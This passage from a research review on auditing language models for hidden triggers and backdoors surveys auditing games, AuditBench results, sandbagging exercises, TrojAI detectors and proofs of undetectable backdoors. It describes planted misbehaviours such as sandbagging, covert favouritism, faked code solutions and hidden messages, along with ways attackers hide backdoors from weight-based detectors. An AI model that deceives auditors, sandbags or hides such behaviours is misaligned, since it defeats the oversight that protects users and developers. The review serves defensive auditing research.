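The three successful teams all found the synthetic documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million texts in the pretraining data they received. Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and looked at which autoencoder features became active. One feature concerned errors in reward models and led straight to the documents. Team 2 reached the same kind of feature after cataloguing odd behaviours and using prefilled replies. Team 3 sampled hundreds of replies that began with a pretend hidden scratchpad, and noticed repeated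 mentions of reward models and an Oxford study. It was about to search for those terms when it found the documents by searching for a fictional person's name.

Team 4 identified fewer than 15 percent of the behaviours. The team could in principle have succeeded, because the model described the fictional Oxford study in detail when asked about it directly. But without the training data, the team couldn't rule out that somebody had trained each odd behaviour separately.

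The game is only weak evidence that auditors need the training data. Even if access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be Team 4, the team without access. The data also stated the secret outright, which Marks and colleagues say may have made the game unrealistically easy for the teams that had it. The game included no clean model, so it can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

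Each of the four human teams could play the auditing game only once, because afterwards it knew the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), Anthropic researchers replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the game in 13 percent of its runs and tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. When an outer loop ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a copy of the model for others to use, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

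The single agent therefore missed the behaviour in 87 percent of runs and the combined version in 58 percent, although both had the kind of access with which all three human teams succeeded. If single-agent runs were independent and somebody could always recognise the right answer, four runs would give a success rate of about 43 percent. The combined version used many agents and did no better, which suggests that the agents kept making the same mistakes or that the outer loop sometimes overlooked a correct finding. The researchers also developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on a new one.

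A second agent held hundreds of conversations with test models and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A third agent wrote tests for a behaviour that the researchers had described to it. Its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 percent of runs. The failures were mostly on subtle or rare behaviours, even though the agent had the description.

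### Fifty-six models and ten guesses

AuditBench covers many more models. For each of 14 behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues trained four copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to have it. Two copies learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and two from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess. For one copy in each pair they used only examples of good denials, and for the other they also penalised confessions.

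The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that each model had a planted behaviour but not what it was. After writing 25,000 tokens, it named ten possible behaviours. An attempt succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten correct. The agent made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools.

The agent missed the behaviour in 64.5 percent of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 42 percent with the best tool. In that tool, a helper model writes many passages of ordinary text and the suspect model continues them.

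The best tool worked mainly on the models trained on documents, where it succeeded in 86.6 percent of attempts against the weaker secrecy training and 82.6 percent against the stronger. Its overall success rate was 58.0 percent, which implies an average of only about 31 percent on the models trained on conversations. The lower figure is more relevant to most planted triggers, because an attacker usually trains on examples of the misbehaviour. On the conversation-trained models with the stronger secrecy training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

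Only some of the 14 behaviours are conditional in a way that resembles a hidden trigger.

| When the behaviour appears | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| For one audience or in one situation | Giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers; hiding AI-welfare messages in text when the model believes it is producing synthetic data |
| In one subject or kind of task | Favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions; scepticism about specific AI legislation; invented citations on AI safety; exploitable reward functions; faked solutions to impossible coding problems; withholding information from users who might harm animals |
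| Depending on how the conversation goes | Growing enthusiasm; growing defensiveness about objects; agreement with a user's mistakes |
| In most conversations | Flattery; self-promotion; encouraging emotional attachment |

The last group raises the average, because ordinary chat reliably revealed those three behaviours. But a narrow condition doesn't always make a behaviour hard to find. With chat alone, the agent identified the concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but the agreement with users' mistakes in only 17.

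The favouritism towards Anthropic researchers is the closest to a planted trigger. The agent rarely found it with chat alone, and none of the tools that read the model's activations helped. In conversations set up by a helper model, the suspect model wrote the user's turns and produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the suspect model treated staff of different AI companies. With the weaker secrecy training, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one. The trigger appeared in the user's turns that the model wrote, as it did in the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built for fixed phrases.

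### Evidence that the auditor doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the agent's conclusions. On the model that fakes solutions to coding problems, a sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked whether the model was writing answers to fit the tests. On the model that becomes more enthusiastic, Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

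In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. The Petri summaries sometimes distracted agents from testing the suspect model. Agents that read the summaries sent the model about a third as many test messages as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used their messages to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Access to the summaries lowered the success rate from 35.5 to 30.9 percent.

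Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent would probably make better use of this evidence. But the people in the sandbagging game described below also disregarded their best signal, so the difficulty isn't limited to weak agents.

In the first version of the AuditBench models with the stronger secrecy training, Sheshadri and colleagues accidentally included training examples in which the target text was a user's message. As a result, some of the models finished a reply and then invented the user's next message. A later scan found this in 20.3 percent of the sampled transcripts. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, and the rates given here are from the corrected version. The scoring had counted only planted behaviours, so an agent that reported the accidental one would have received no credit.

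Other researchers have since reused these tools and models under different rules. *Distill to Detect* (2026) ran the AuditBench agent and Petri 30 times each on models with hidden preferences. Both auditors were told to look for a preference but not which one, and a run counted as a success only if the final report named the actual preference, such as owls or Fanta. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) allows its blind auditor a single guess, which may be that the model has no hidden behaviour. According to the auditor's instructions, many planted behaviours can't appear in answers to general audit questions, so the auditor has to rely mainly on the model's descriptions of itself. This is a serious restriction when the trigger is narrow, because models have been worse at naming their triggers than their payloads.

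### Audits that include innocent models

An auditor who always reports a hidden behaviour would do well in the exercises so far. Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, designed their sandbagging game to penalise this strategy. The red team supplied five models, two of which sandbagged (deliberately underperformed on some tests) and three of which did not. The blue team, of three or four people, knew what kind of fault to look for and which five sets of tests it might affect. It also had a smaller model that it knew did not sandbag.

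The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which it could read transcripts, try prompts and probe activations. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90 percent probability of sandbagging and each innocent one at most 50 percent, with evidence that the referee found clear enough. These were its probabilities:

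| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent, a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

In phase one the team missed Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models, and flagged all three innocent ones, so it classified one model out of five correctly. It wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In phase two it caught Cedar but missed Oak, the other sandbagging model, after losing confidence that Oak was sandbagging. It still flagged two innocent models, so it classified two out of five correctly. Declaring every model innocent would have been correct for three. Taylor and colleagues think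 the team may have exaggerated its probabilities to improve its chances under the rules.

Both sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker Llama model, so their mistakes looked like those of an honest but less capable model. Yew was that weaker model, and the team found it suspicious because they expected a model of its size to do better. Finding prompts that raised a model's score was no better as evidence of sandbagging, because those prompts often helped models that were not sandbagging just as much.

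The deception probes gave mixed results. They correctly scored Cedar high across many tasks and, if trusted, would have prevented the auditing team's worst mistake. But double negatives and repeated answer options also raised the scores, as the red team had expected when it trained Baobab and Oak to produce both. Maple's scores looked high against a small sample of ordinary chats, but Taylor and colleagues later found that the difference disappeared with a larger sample. For Oak, the auditing team's own checks showed that the probe wasn't working, so the team rightly ignored the result. With one correct signal among several false ones, the team relied mostly on transcripts and prompts.

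Training worked better. The team fine-tuned models on a single correct answer to a test question and measured how much their scores rose. Cedar improved sharply on many tasks. The team ran out of time before training Yew, so its suspicion of that model didn't change. It also had no time to try the method on Oak's hacking challenges, where training later raised the score by 35 percentage points. But training also raised the score of Baobab, a benign model, by 10 points on difficult science questions, and the team continued to suspect it. Fuzzing, which the researchers tried only after the game, would probably not have settled the matter.

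This game was easier in one way than a real search for a hidden trigger. The password-locked models underperformed by default, so the auditors saw the misbehaviour all the time but failed to recognise it. With a dormant trigger, they would have had to find the trigger before they could see the misbehaviour. The game was also harder in one way, because the rules prevented the auditors from working out which public model each suspect model came from, which a real auditor would certainly try to do.

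An earlier trial game shows how much detection depends on the red team's effort. It also had two sandbagging models and three innocent ones, but the red team kept the models simple and barely tried to mislead the blue team. In 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one sandbagging model, was moderately suspicious of the other, and flagged no innocent models.

The best result came from another exercise that included innocent models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor examined five models. They caught all three that Anthropic had trained to commit sabotage and flagged neither of the other two. The automated auditor alone had caught only one. Nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result is little evidence of how often audits miss concealed triggers. Even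 for overt saboteurs, three detections out of three are compatible with a miss rate of up to 63 percent.

### Choosing between two models

In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), the red team trained two similar models, only one of which had a hidden behaviour, and the blue team had to identify that model and say what was wrong with it. A wrong choice is both a miss and a false alarm, and a random guess picks the right model half the time. The red team also released hints about the inputs that mattered, which makes this game unusually close to an audit in which only the trigger's rough domain is known.

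Two of the six rounds used image classifiers. In the first, a small red triangle in the corner made one classifier label any picture as a truck. The blue team altered images slightly to confuse both classifiers and compared their errors. The team identified the bad classifier in 82 percent of cases, and in all cases after receiving a hint to look at trucks, but it never reconstructed the triangle.

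The four language-model rounds went as follows.

| Hidden behaviour | Hints | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uses private data about the user from a secret system prompt | None needed | A prefilled scratchpad revealed the full instructions |
| Claims that incurable diseases have cures | A request for stories about cancer patients | The stories ended happily, but the team didn't work out the behaviour |
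| Promotes the detergent brand Tide | Prompts about the relevant context | The model invented companies named after Tide |
| Has lost its knowledge of Harry Potter | Very strong | One model found the book titles much more surprising than the other did |

In the second of these rounds, the auditing team could tell which model was altered because only one contained low-rank adapters. The adapters were an accidental by-product of how the red team had trained the model, and they didn't reveal what it did. Balappanawar and colleagues conclude that audits of language models generally need some hint about the affected inputs.

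The hints mattered because the team could use them to choose what to ask. General benchmarks gave weak signals or none, while a story about a cancer patient or a question about laundry produced odd responses fairly quickly. Knowing the rough domain seems most useful when almost any prompt within it triggers the behaviour, as in these rounds. Lamerton and Roger's auditors knew the activation condition, a much more specific clue, but still found nothing by prompting.

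### Detectors that know what kind of fault to expect

Some tests evaluate an automatic detector instead of an auditor's judgement. In the benchmark that Hughes and colleagues described on LessWrong, the defender has to find the trigger, given the model's weights and the payload (such as complying with harmful requests) but not the training data.

The best scan in the study discussed earlier recovered the planted trigger in 42 percent of cases, and gradient searches never did. A simpler scan tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers, and ranked them by how often each produced the payload. The planted trigger ranked near the top for most of the models, but many other tokens also produced the payload. On Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked in the middle. The backdoored models had also become easier to jailbreak in general, so the defender could tell that something was wrong without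 finding the trigger. That might be enough for a developer deciding whether to release the model, but an investigator who wants to know who planted the backdoor needs the trigger itself.

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload without being given the payload's wording. Hughes and colleagues therefore seem to go too far in arguing that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing its payload. They reason that every model has countless harmless phrases that change its behaviour, such as "Respond Spanish:" for the output language. They may well be right about payloads that vary from one reply to the next.

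TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme described under trigger inversion, tested detectors from several teams on models the teams had never seen. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. They also found that a detector built for one kind of AI often fails on another, and that defenders can't be certain they have removed a backdoor completely. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

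In a 2024 language-model round, detectors from four teams perfectly separated backdoored models from clean ones (AUC 1.0). But the organisers had admitted only models in which every trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time. When they later ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four did roughly as well as guessing. Lamerton and Roger's politician-favouring models misbehaved in about 70 percent of triggered conversations, so they would not have qualified for the original test.

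Unreliable triggers don't always lower a detector's score by much. In a round on question answering, the organisers made the same comparison with every detector submitted up to March 2024. Most scores fell, but the median drop in AUC was under 0.05, even though most of the weaker triggers worked rather badly. So it isn't clear why the language-model detectors' scores fell more, and 12 models are too few to find out.

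TrojAI's testers also trained linear probes on triggered and untriggered prompts from the language-model round. The best layer's AUC averaged 0.998 when the backdoor had been planted with the payload straight after the trigger, and 0.865 when the payload came at a random point later in the text. The length of the trigger and the share of poisoned data made little difference, so the result depended more on where the makers of the test models had put the payload.

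### The results side by side

The table lists misses and false alarms separately. "None tested" means that the exercise had no clean model, so an auditor could not raise a false alarm.

| Exercise | What the auditor knew | Effort | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, teams with data | Nothing at first, then one symptom | 1.5 to 31 researcher-hours | 0 of 3 teams | None tested |
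| Marks and colleagues, replies only | The same | Over 70 researcher-hours | 1 of 1 team | None tested |
| Anthropic's investigator agent, same game | No description of the objective | One run | 87% of runs | None tested |
| The same agent, combined findings | The same | Many parallel runs | 58% of runs | None tested |
| Taylor and colleagues, trial game | The kind of fault and the tests affected | 40 person-hours | 1 of 2 models | 0 of 3 models |
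| Taylor and colleagues, phase one | The same | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 models |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase two | The same | 80 more person-hours | 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 models |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Audit for sabotage | A person and an agent | 0 of 3 models | 0 of 2 models |
| AuditBench, chat only | That a behaviour exists | 25,000 tokens | 64.5% of attempts | None tested |
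| AuditBench, best tool | The same | 25,000 tokens | 42% of attempts | None tested |
| Balappanawar and colleagues, language models | That one of two models is bad, plus hints | Four rounds | 1 of 4 behaviours | A wrong choice counts as both |
| Hughes and colleagues, best scan | The payload | Automatic | 58% of triggers | Many other tokens also worked |
| TrojAI, reliable triggers | Labelled examples of backdoored models | Automatic | AUC of 1.0 for the best four | Included in the AUC |
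| TrojAI, less reliable triggers | The same | Automatic | AUC down to about 0.5 | Included in the AUC |

An average of these miss rates would mean very little, because the exercises count different things as a miss. A miss can be a team's failure to explain an objective, an agent's failure to name a behaviour or a program's failure to find a token. The average would also depend on the weighting. AuditBench would dominate it if every attempt counted equally, because it has 896 attempts for each set of tools, but if every exercise counted equally, the two sandbagging models would have as much influence as AuditBench's 56 models.

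The auditors also differed in what they knew beforehand, which can change the result for the same model, as it did in Lamerton and Roger's tests. According to the full title of *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), what an automated auditor elicits can depend on the context it receives. Unlike a person checking an ordinary release, the auditors in most of these exercises knew at least that something was probably wrong.

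The number of attempts also makes some results look more precise than they are. If AuditBench's 896 attempts with chat were independent, the standard error of the 35.5 percent success rate would be about 1.6 percentage points. But the agent tends to find a given behaviour in either nearly every attempt or hardly any. If success rates vary across the 14 behaviours with a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error is about 9 points. The sandbagging game is far less precise, because missing one model out of two is compatible with almost any miss rate. Taylor and colleagues say their ten models and single blue team can't support quantitative estimates.

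Success rates also depend on the scoring rules. AuditBench accepts ten guesses, so if each were equally likely to be right, a 58 percent success rate would mean that a single guess was right only 8 percent of the time. The first guess is presumably better than the tenth, so the real figure for one guess is probably higher. Still, an auditor who reported all ten to a developer would be sending mostly false leads. Marks and colleagues set a much harder standard, requiring a correct explanation and over 90 percent of a long list.

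It is unclear whether planted behaviours make these tests too easy or too hard. Kocher and colleagues relay the argument that narrow fine-tunes are unrealistically easy to detect because of the traces described earlier. But Taylor and colleagues point out that models trained directly to sandbag may be harder to catch than models that come to sandbag by accident. A model that underperforms as a result of its own reasoning might reveal this in what it writes, whereas their models had no need to reason about it.

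### Found or not found, and how much was searched

Most of these exercises record whether the auditor found the behaviour. Few measure coverage, the share of relevant inputs or conditions that were tested. The 90 percent rule used by Marks and colleagues comes close, because it is based on how many of 52 known behaviours a team listed. The figure of 7 out of 10 for Anthropic's second agent also comes close. But both count the behaviours found rather than the inputs tested, and a team could list a behaviour after reading about it in the training data without ever sending a prompt that triggered it.

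An agent examining a model with a hidden trigger can fail to report the behaviour for three reasons. It may never send a prompt that contains the trigger, it may send one and get a normal reply, or it may see the misbehaviour and misunderstand it. The chance that the agent reports the behaviour is the product of its chances of getting past each obstacle, as in the earlier calculation of how many prompts a search needs.

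A success rate of 6 percent could mean that the prompts hit the trigger in only 6 percent of runs and the grader caught the misbehaviour each time, or that they hit it in every run and the grader missed the resulting misbehaviour in 94 percent of them. The audit needs more varied prompts in the first case and a better grader in the second.

The organisers of a game could easily separate these cases, since they know the trigger and can search the transcripts for it. Sheshadri and colleagues did something similar for their tools, checking separately whether the output contained strong evidence and whether the agent reached the right answer, but they didn't do the same for the agent's prompts. For the model that favours Anthropic researchers, it would be useful to know in how many failed runs the agent ever claimed to work at Anthropic.

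## Ordering the methods and reporting a search that found nothing

Every search method misses some kinds of trigger, so an auditor will usually need several. Their order matters because some methods produce guesses and others need a guess to start from. For example, a weight comparison returns a list of suspicious words even if the auditor doesn't know the payload, while trigger inversion works best once the auditor knows it.

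An auditor who can see the training data should first read the documents about the suspected domain, since one poisoned example can reveal both the trigger and the payload. Otherwise, the starting point depends on the auditor's access and the kind of trigger they suspect.

| Access | Fixed phrase | Topic or type of user | Situation or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies only | Prompts that each contain many words from the domain | Prompts that cover every pair or triple of attributes | The same, with the situation placed in system prompts and tool results, then simulated conversations |
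| Weights | Search of leaked training text, then greedy growth | A probe to rank a large pool of domain prompts | A probe, or a feature search if the payload is known |
| Weights and a reference model | Weight comparison, then the phrase searches | Weight comparison, then a reference trained to match the suspect, to rank groups of prompts | The same, with groups that differ only in the situation |

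The methods in the lower two rows mostly help an auditor choose prompts, so they should come before the prompting in the first row but can't replace it. On AuditBench's easiest models, Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that read or alter the model's internals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, far less than the best prompting tool did. On models trained on conversations, these tools made almost no difference. An auditor who has the model's weights should therefore keep a good part of the budget for prompting.

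The auditor then uses each result as input to another method. Words from a weight comparison become new values in the list of attributes. If a prompt built from that list produces an odd reply, matched pairs show which parts of the prompt caused it. If the auditor learns the payload before the trigger, it is worth repeating the phrase and feature searches with that payload as the target. Finally, the auditor has to test every lead on new prompts and near misses in the unaltered suspect model.

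It also helps to keep the raw output of each method. Khilar trained eight models to evade the weight statistic that finds trigger words. The trigger no longer came first in the combined ranking, but in all eight models it still came first in the ranking for at least one part of the network. An auditor who reads the separate rankings will have more false leads to check, but might catch an attacker who prepared only for the combined one.

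An auditor whose search found nothing should widen the domain if the search would probably have found a trigger inside it. If the same methods also miss test triggers planted in the domain, the auditor should improve the methods first, because adding more subjects would only leave less effort for each one.

Before seeing any results, the auditor should agree with the model's owner on an acceptable probability of a hidden trigger, and stop searching once the estimated probability falls to that level. The search can also end when most of the remaining probability lies outside the domain or in kinds of trigger that the available methods can't find. The owner can then reject the model or monitor it in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats monitoring, fixed tests and adversarial auditing as separate sources of evidence and discusses the limits of each.

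### A worked audit

The figures in this example are invented. A government purchasing office wants to buy a coding assistant that a contractor fine-tuned from an open-weight model. A former employee of the contractor has warned that the assistant writes insecure code for some government clients, but doesn't know which. The office has the assistant's weights and can download the base model for comparison.

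The auditors think there is a 10 percent chance that the assistant has a hidden trigger. They assign 8 of those percentage points to a trigger connected with public bodies and 2 to some other trigger. They check that their copy is the one the office would install, with the same compression.

The auditors start by comparing the assistant's weights with the base model's. No neuron has changed far more than the rest. The changes respond most strongly to words such as "ministry", "tender" and "municipal". A contractor that sells to governments would train on such text anyway, so this isn't evidence of a backdoor. But the auditors had left local councils off their list of clients, so they add them.

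The auditors run the phrase searches next. They look for recurring strings in text that the assistant leaks, then build phrases up from 800 words used in government work. They test the 60 best candidates on new coding tasks, and none raises the rate of vulnerable code.

For the main search, they vary six attributes of the prompt: the client (20 values), the task (10), the country (10), the programming language (5), where the client's name appears (4) and the date (4). Covering every combination of values for any three attributes takes at least 20 × 10 × 10 = 2,000 prompts, and they use 2,600. They collect three replies to each prompt from the assistant and three from the base model. Both models write vulnerable code about 10 percent of the time.

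The auditors sample ten more replies to any prompt where at least two of the assistant's first three replies are vulnerable. If a trigger works 70 percent of the time, about 82 percent of the prompts containing it will meet this threshold. About 73 of the 2,600 prompts should meet it by chance, and 76 do. A trigger that reliable should make about seven of the ten new replies vulnerable, but no prompt produces more than four.

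The auditors also compare clients and find the highest rate for a water authority, where 55 of 390 replies (14 percent) are vulnerable. With 20 clients, chance alone would produce a result this high about one time in ten. They write 1,100 new matched pairs of prompts, one naming the water authority and the other a private company, which gives them an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from 10 to 14 percent. The assistant writes vulnerable code for 113 of the water authority prompts and 109 of the private company prompts, so the auditors drop the lead.

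They then train the base model to match the assistant's activations on ordinary coding prompts, and use the remaining differences to rank 300 groups of domain prompts. The top groups concern courts and defence, but fifty more prompts from each produce normal code. They also find nothing in 80 simulated sessions where the assistant works on a repository and only file names, licence headers or tool results identify the client.

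Finally, they use about 15 percent of their remaining prompts on neighbouring areas, such as hospitals and private defence firms, and a few on ordinary coding work. They find no misbehaviour. The purchasing office now wants to know how much safer the assistant looks than before the audit.

### Planting triggers to test the audit

How much a search that found nothing counts as evidence against a trigger depends on how often the same audit would miss a real one. The auditors can estimate this with planted controls. Someone outside the audit team takes copies of the suspect model and fine-tunes each to misbehave under a different condition in the suspected domain. Other copies get similar fine-tuning on harmless data. The auditors examine all the copies and the original in random order, without knowing which is which. The share of planted triggers they miss is an estimate of the audit's false-negative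 rate.

AuditBench describes a way to plant the behaviour. For its conversation-trained models, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter for a single pass over 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They then tested every model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour. This test matters because failing to find a planted trigger counts as a miss only if the trigger works. Also training on near misses, which are prompts that resemble the trigger but get ordinary responses, would make the control harder.

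The auditors must compare the controls with the same reference model they use in the real audit. If they compared a control with the original suspect model, the difference would consist almost entirely of the planted behaviour. In the real audit, the hidden behaviour is mixed with everything else the contractor taught the model, so the controls would look much easier than the real task.

Repeating a full audit on 20 or more copies would be too expensive for most human teams, but AI agents can do much of the work. Human auditors also get better with practice and may learn the habits of whoever planted the triggers. Auditing the original suspect model at a random point among the controls spreads that effect evenly.

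Suppose the purchasing office's auditors examine 20 planted controls and five harmless ones, with these results:

| Kind of trigger | Controls | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | 8 | 1 |
| Type of client or task | 8 | 3 |
| Combination of several conditions | 4 | 3 |
| All | 20 | 7 |

The auditors flag none of the five harmless copies but miss 35 percent of the planted triggers. If they estimate that a real attacker would use a fixed phrase 20 percent of the time, a type of client or task 50 percent and a combination 30 percent, the weighted miss rate is 44 percent.

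These controls measure how well this team, with these tools and this budget, finds triggers like the ones planted. They can't show whether the team chose the right domain, and they give little evidence about kinds of trigger that the person planting them didn't think of. They also don't cover an attacker who knows the auditors' methods. Khilar's weight statistic found a word from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, so ordinary controls would have suggested a miss rate near zero. But it found no trigger words in any of 16 models where the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers it examines and filled those layers with harmless changes. When those changes were random noise, the backdoor worked as well as before.

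### What a clean result does to the probability

Let $p$ be the probability of a hidden trigger before the audit and $b$ the chance that the audit misses one. If the audit never raises false alarms, the probability after a clean result is

$$\frac{pb}{pb + 1 - p}.$$

With a prior of 10 percent and the 42 percent miss rate of AuditBench's best tool, this gives about 4.5 percent. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have a trigger. The audit would miss 42 of those and pass all 900 clean models, so 42 of the 942 models that passed would have a trigger.

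If a search has a miss rate of $b$, finding nothing multiplies the odds that a trigger exists by $b$. Lowering the probability of a trigger from 10 percent to 1 percent would require a miss rate of about 9 percent. AuditBench's best tool missed roughly 69 percent of behaviours trained on conversations, and a search with that miss rate would lower the probability only from 10 percent to 7 percent.

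False alarms make a clean result slightly less reassuring. If the audit wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean models, then $1-p$ in the formula becomes $(1-p)(1-f)$. With $f$ at 20 percent, the 4.5 percent in the first example becomes 5.5 percent.

For the purchasing office, the auditors should apply the 44 percent miss rate only to the part of their suspicion that concerned public bodies. They did little to test the rest, so it is safest to leave it unchanged. The new probability is

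$$\frac{0.08 \times 0.44 + 0.02}{0.08 \times 0.44 + 0.02 + 0.90} \approx 5.8\%.$$

Several weeks of work have therefore not quite halved the risk. Even a perfect search of the domain would have left a risk of 2.2 percent. An office that wanted the risk below 1 percent would have to search beyond public bodies or get better evidence about how the contractor trained the assistant.

### Methods with the same blind spot

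Multiplying the miss rates of several methods gives their combined miss rate only if a trigger that evades one method is no more likely than other triggers to evade the next. Under that condition, three methods that each miss half of all triggers would together miss an eighth.

Suppose that in the worked audit, the weight comparison missed 60 percent of the planted controls, the phrase searches missed 65 percent and the domain prompts missed 55 percent. If the misses were independent, all three methods together would miss about 21 percent, but suppose they missed 35 percent. All three found some of the fixed phrases, and two never found a trigger that combined conditions.

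In Khilar's tests on a small model, four ways of hiding a backdoor from the weight statistic each led to misses on two of eight models. The same two models, both with the trigger "Pelican dossier", were missed every time, so 25 percent of the backdoors escaped all four tests. If the tests had been independent, a backdoor would have had about a 0.4 percent chance of escaping all of them.

Methods can also complement each other. On AuditBench, giving the chat agent summaries of Petri's conversations made it less likely to find the concern for animals (37 of 64 attempts, down from 60) but more likely to find the tendency to agree with users' mistakes (41, up from 17). The two setups did about equally well overall on these behaviours, so an auditor would learn more by running each once than by running either twice.

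If $w_k$ is the probability that the trigger is of kind $k$, and $b_{jk}$ is the chance that method $j$ misses that kind, a better estimate of the combined miss rate is

$$b = \sum_k w_k \prod_j b_{jk}.$$

This still assumes that the misses are independent within each kind. Even that assumption can fail, since "Pelican dossier" was a fixed phrase like the others. The safest approach is to run the whole sequence on every planted control and count the controls that every method missed.

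### How little a small sample shows

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built missed 5 of 41 models with a fixed payload, or 12 percent. With a sample that small, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 26 percent. Across that range, a clean scan would lower a 10 percent prior probability that a model has a fixed payload to between 0.6 and 2.8 percent.

That range is too narrow, because the 41 models all had the same trigger and payload. If they were only as informative as ten independent backdoors, the range would be about 3 to 43 percent. Testing more models with the DEPLOYMENT trigger also wouldn't tell us how often the scanner misses a trigger that is a topic.

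The purchasing office's 7 misses in 20 are consistent with a true miss rate between 18 and 57 percent. Even if the auditors had found the trigger in ten out of ten controls, the miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent. They would need about 60 controls without a miss to show that the rate is probably below 5 percent.

### Backdoors that no auditor could find

More controls and better methods can lower the miss rate, but cryptographers have shown that they can't eliminate it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe a model that checks each input for a valid digital signature and misbehaves if it finds one. Only the attacker has the secret key needed to sign an input, so if the signature scheme is secure, an auditor who can only query the model can't find the trigger in any practical amount of time.

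They also hid backdoors from auditors who have the weights, but only in much simpler models. According to Khilar's summary, the result applies to two types of two-layer network whose first-layer weights are supposed to be random. The attacker picks weights that look random but contain a backdoor. Telling them apart from truly random ones would require efficiently solving one of two mathematical problems that researchers believe are hard. Later proofs cover some pretrained image models and one class of deeper networks. In the deeper networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power couldn't detect the backdoor.

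These results rule out finding the trigger as well as detecting the backdoor, because anyone who found the trigger could test it and reveal the backdoor. Srivastava proves a related result for testers without the weights, who can miss the trigger even if it appears in every deployment input. But all the proofs about weights assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, which is very different from fine-tuning a language model on bad examples.

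Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study when defence is possible. In their game, an attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen trigger and on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. The defender sees the changed function and one input, and has to say whether that input is the trigger. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of being right is roughly

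$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this type can label in every possible way.

Surprisingly, the formula implies that a rarer backdoor is easier to defend against. The defender can learn a copy of the function from its outputs on ordinary inputs. If the backdoor affects very few of those inputs, the copy won't include the backdoor, and the copy and the original will give different outputs on the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues do something similar when they train a reference model to match the suspect model on ordinary prompts.

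However, this guarantee has little practical use for a language model. The VC dimension of a large network probably runs to billions, so the guarantee covers only changes that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. Christiano and colleagues also show that, under a strong cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence works for programs in general. An auditor also has to find the trigger beforehand, whereas the defender in their game only has to recognise it when it arrives.

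An argument that Khilar attributes to Kaneko is more hopeful about finding backdoors installed with poisoned data. Such a backdoor works only if the model learns, from training examples, a rule for recognising the trigger. Poisoned data therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn, as checking a digital signature presumably is. Kaneko argues that somebody with the weights can reconstruct any rule that training can learn.

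This seems a good reason to expect audits of poisoned models can improve. It doesn't show that today's tools can reconstruct the rule. The models that evaded Khilar's statistic had all learned their backdoors through training. In the purchasing office's case, the argument would cover a contractor whose data somebody had poisoned, but not one who edited the weights by hand.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

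The same reasoning applies to models that may have developed a hidden behaviour by themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. One of its claims is that there is low expected harm from "unknown severe context-dependent misalignment", meaning serious misbehaviour that appears only under some condition and that nobody has found yet.

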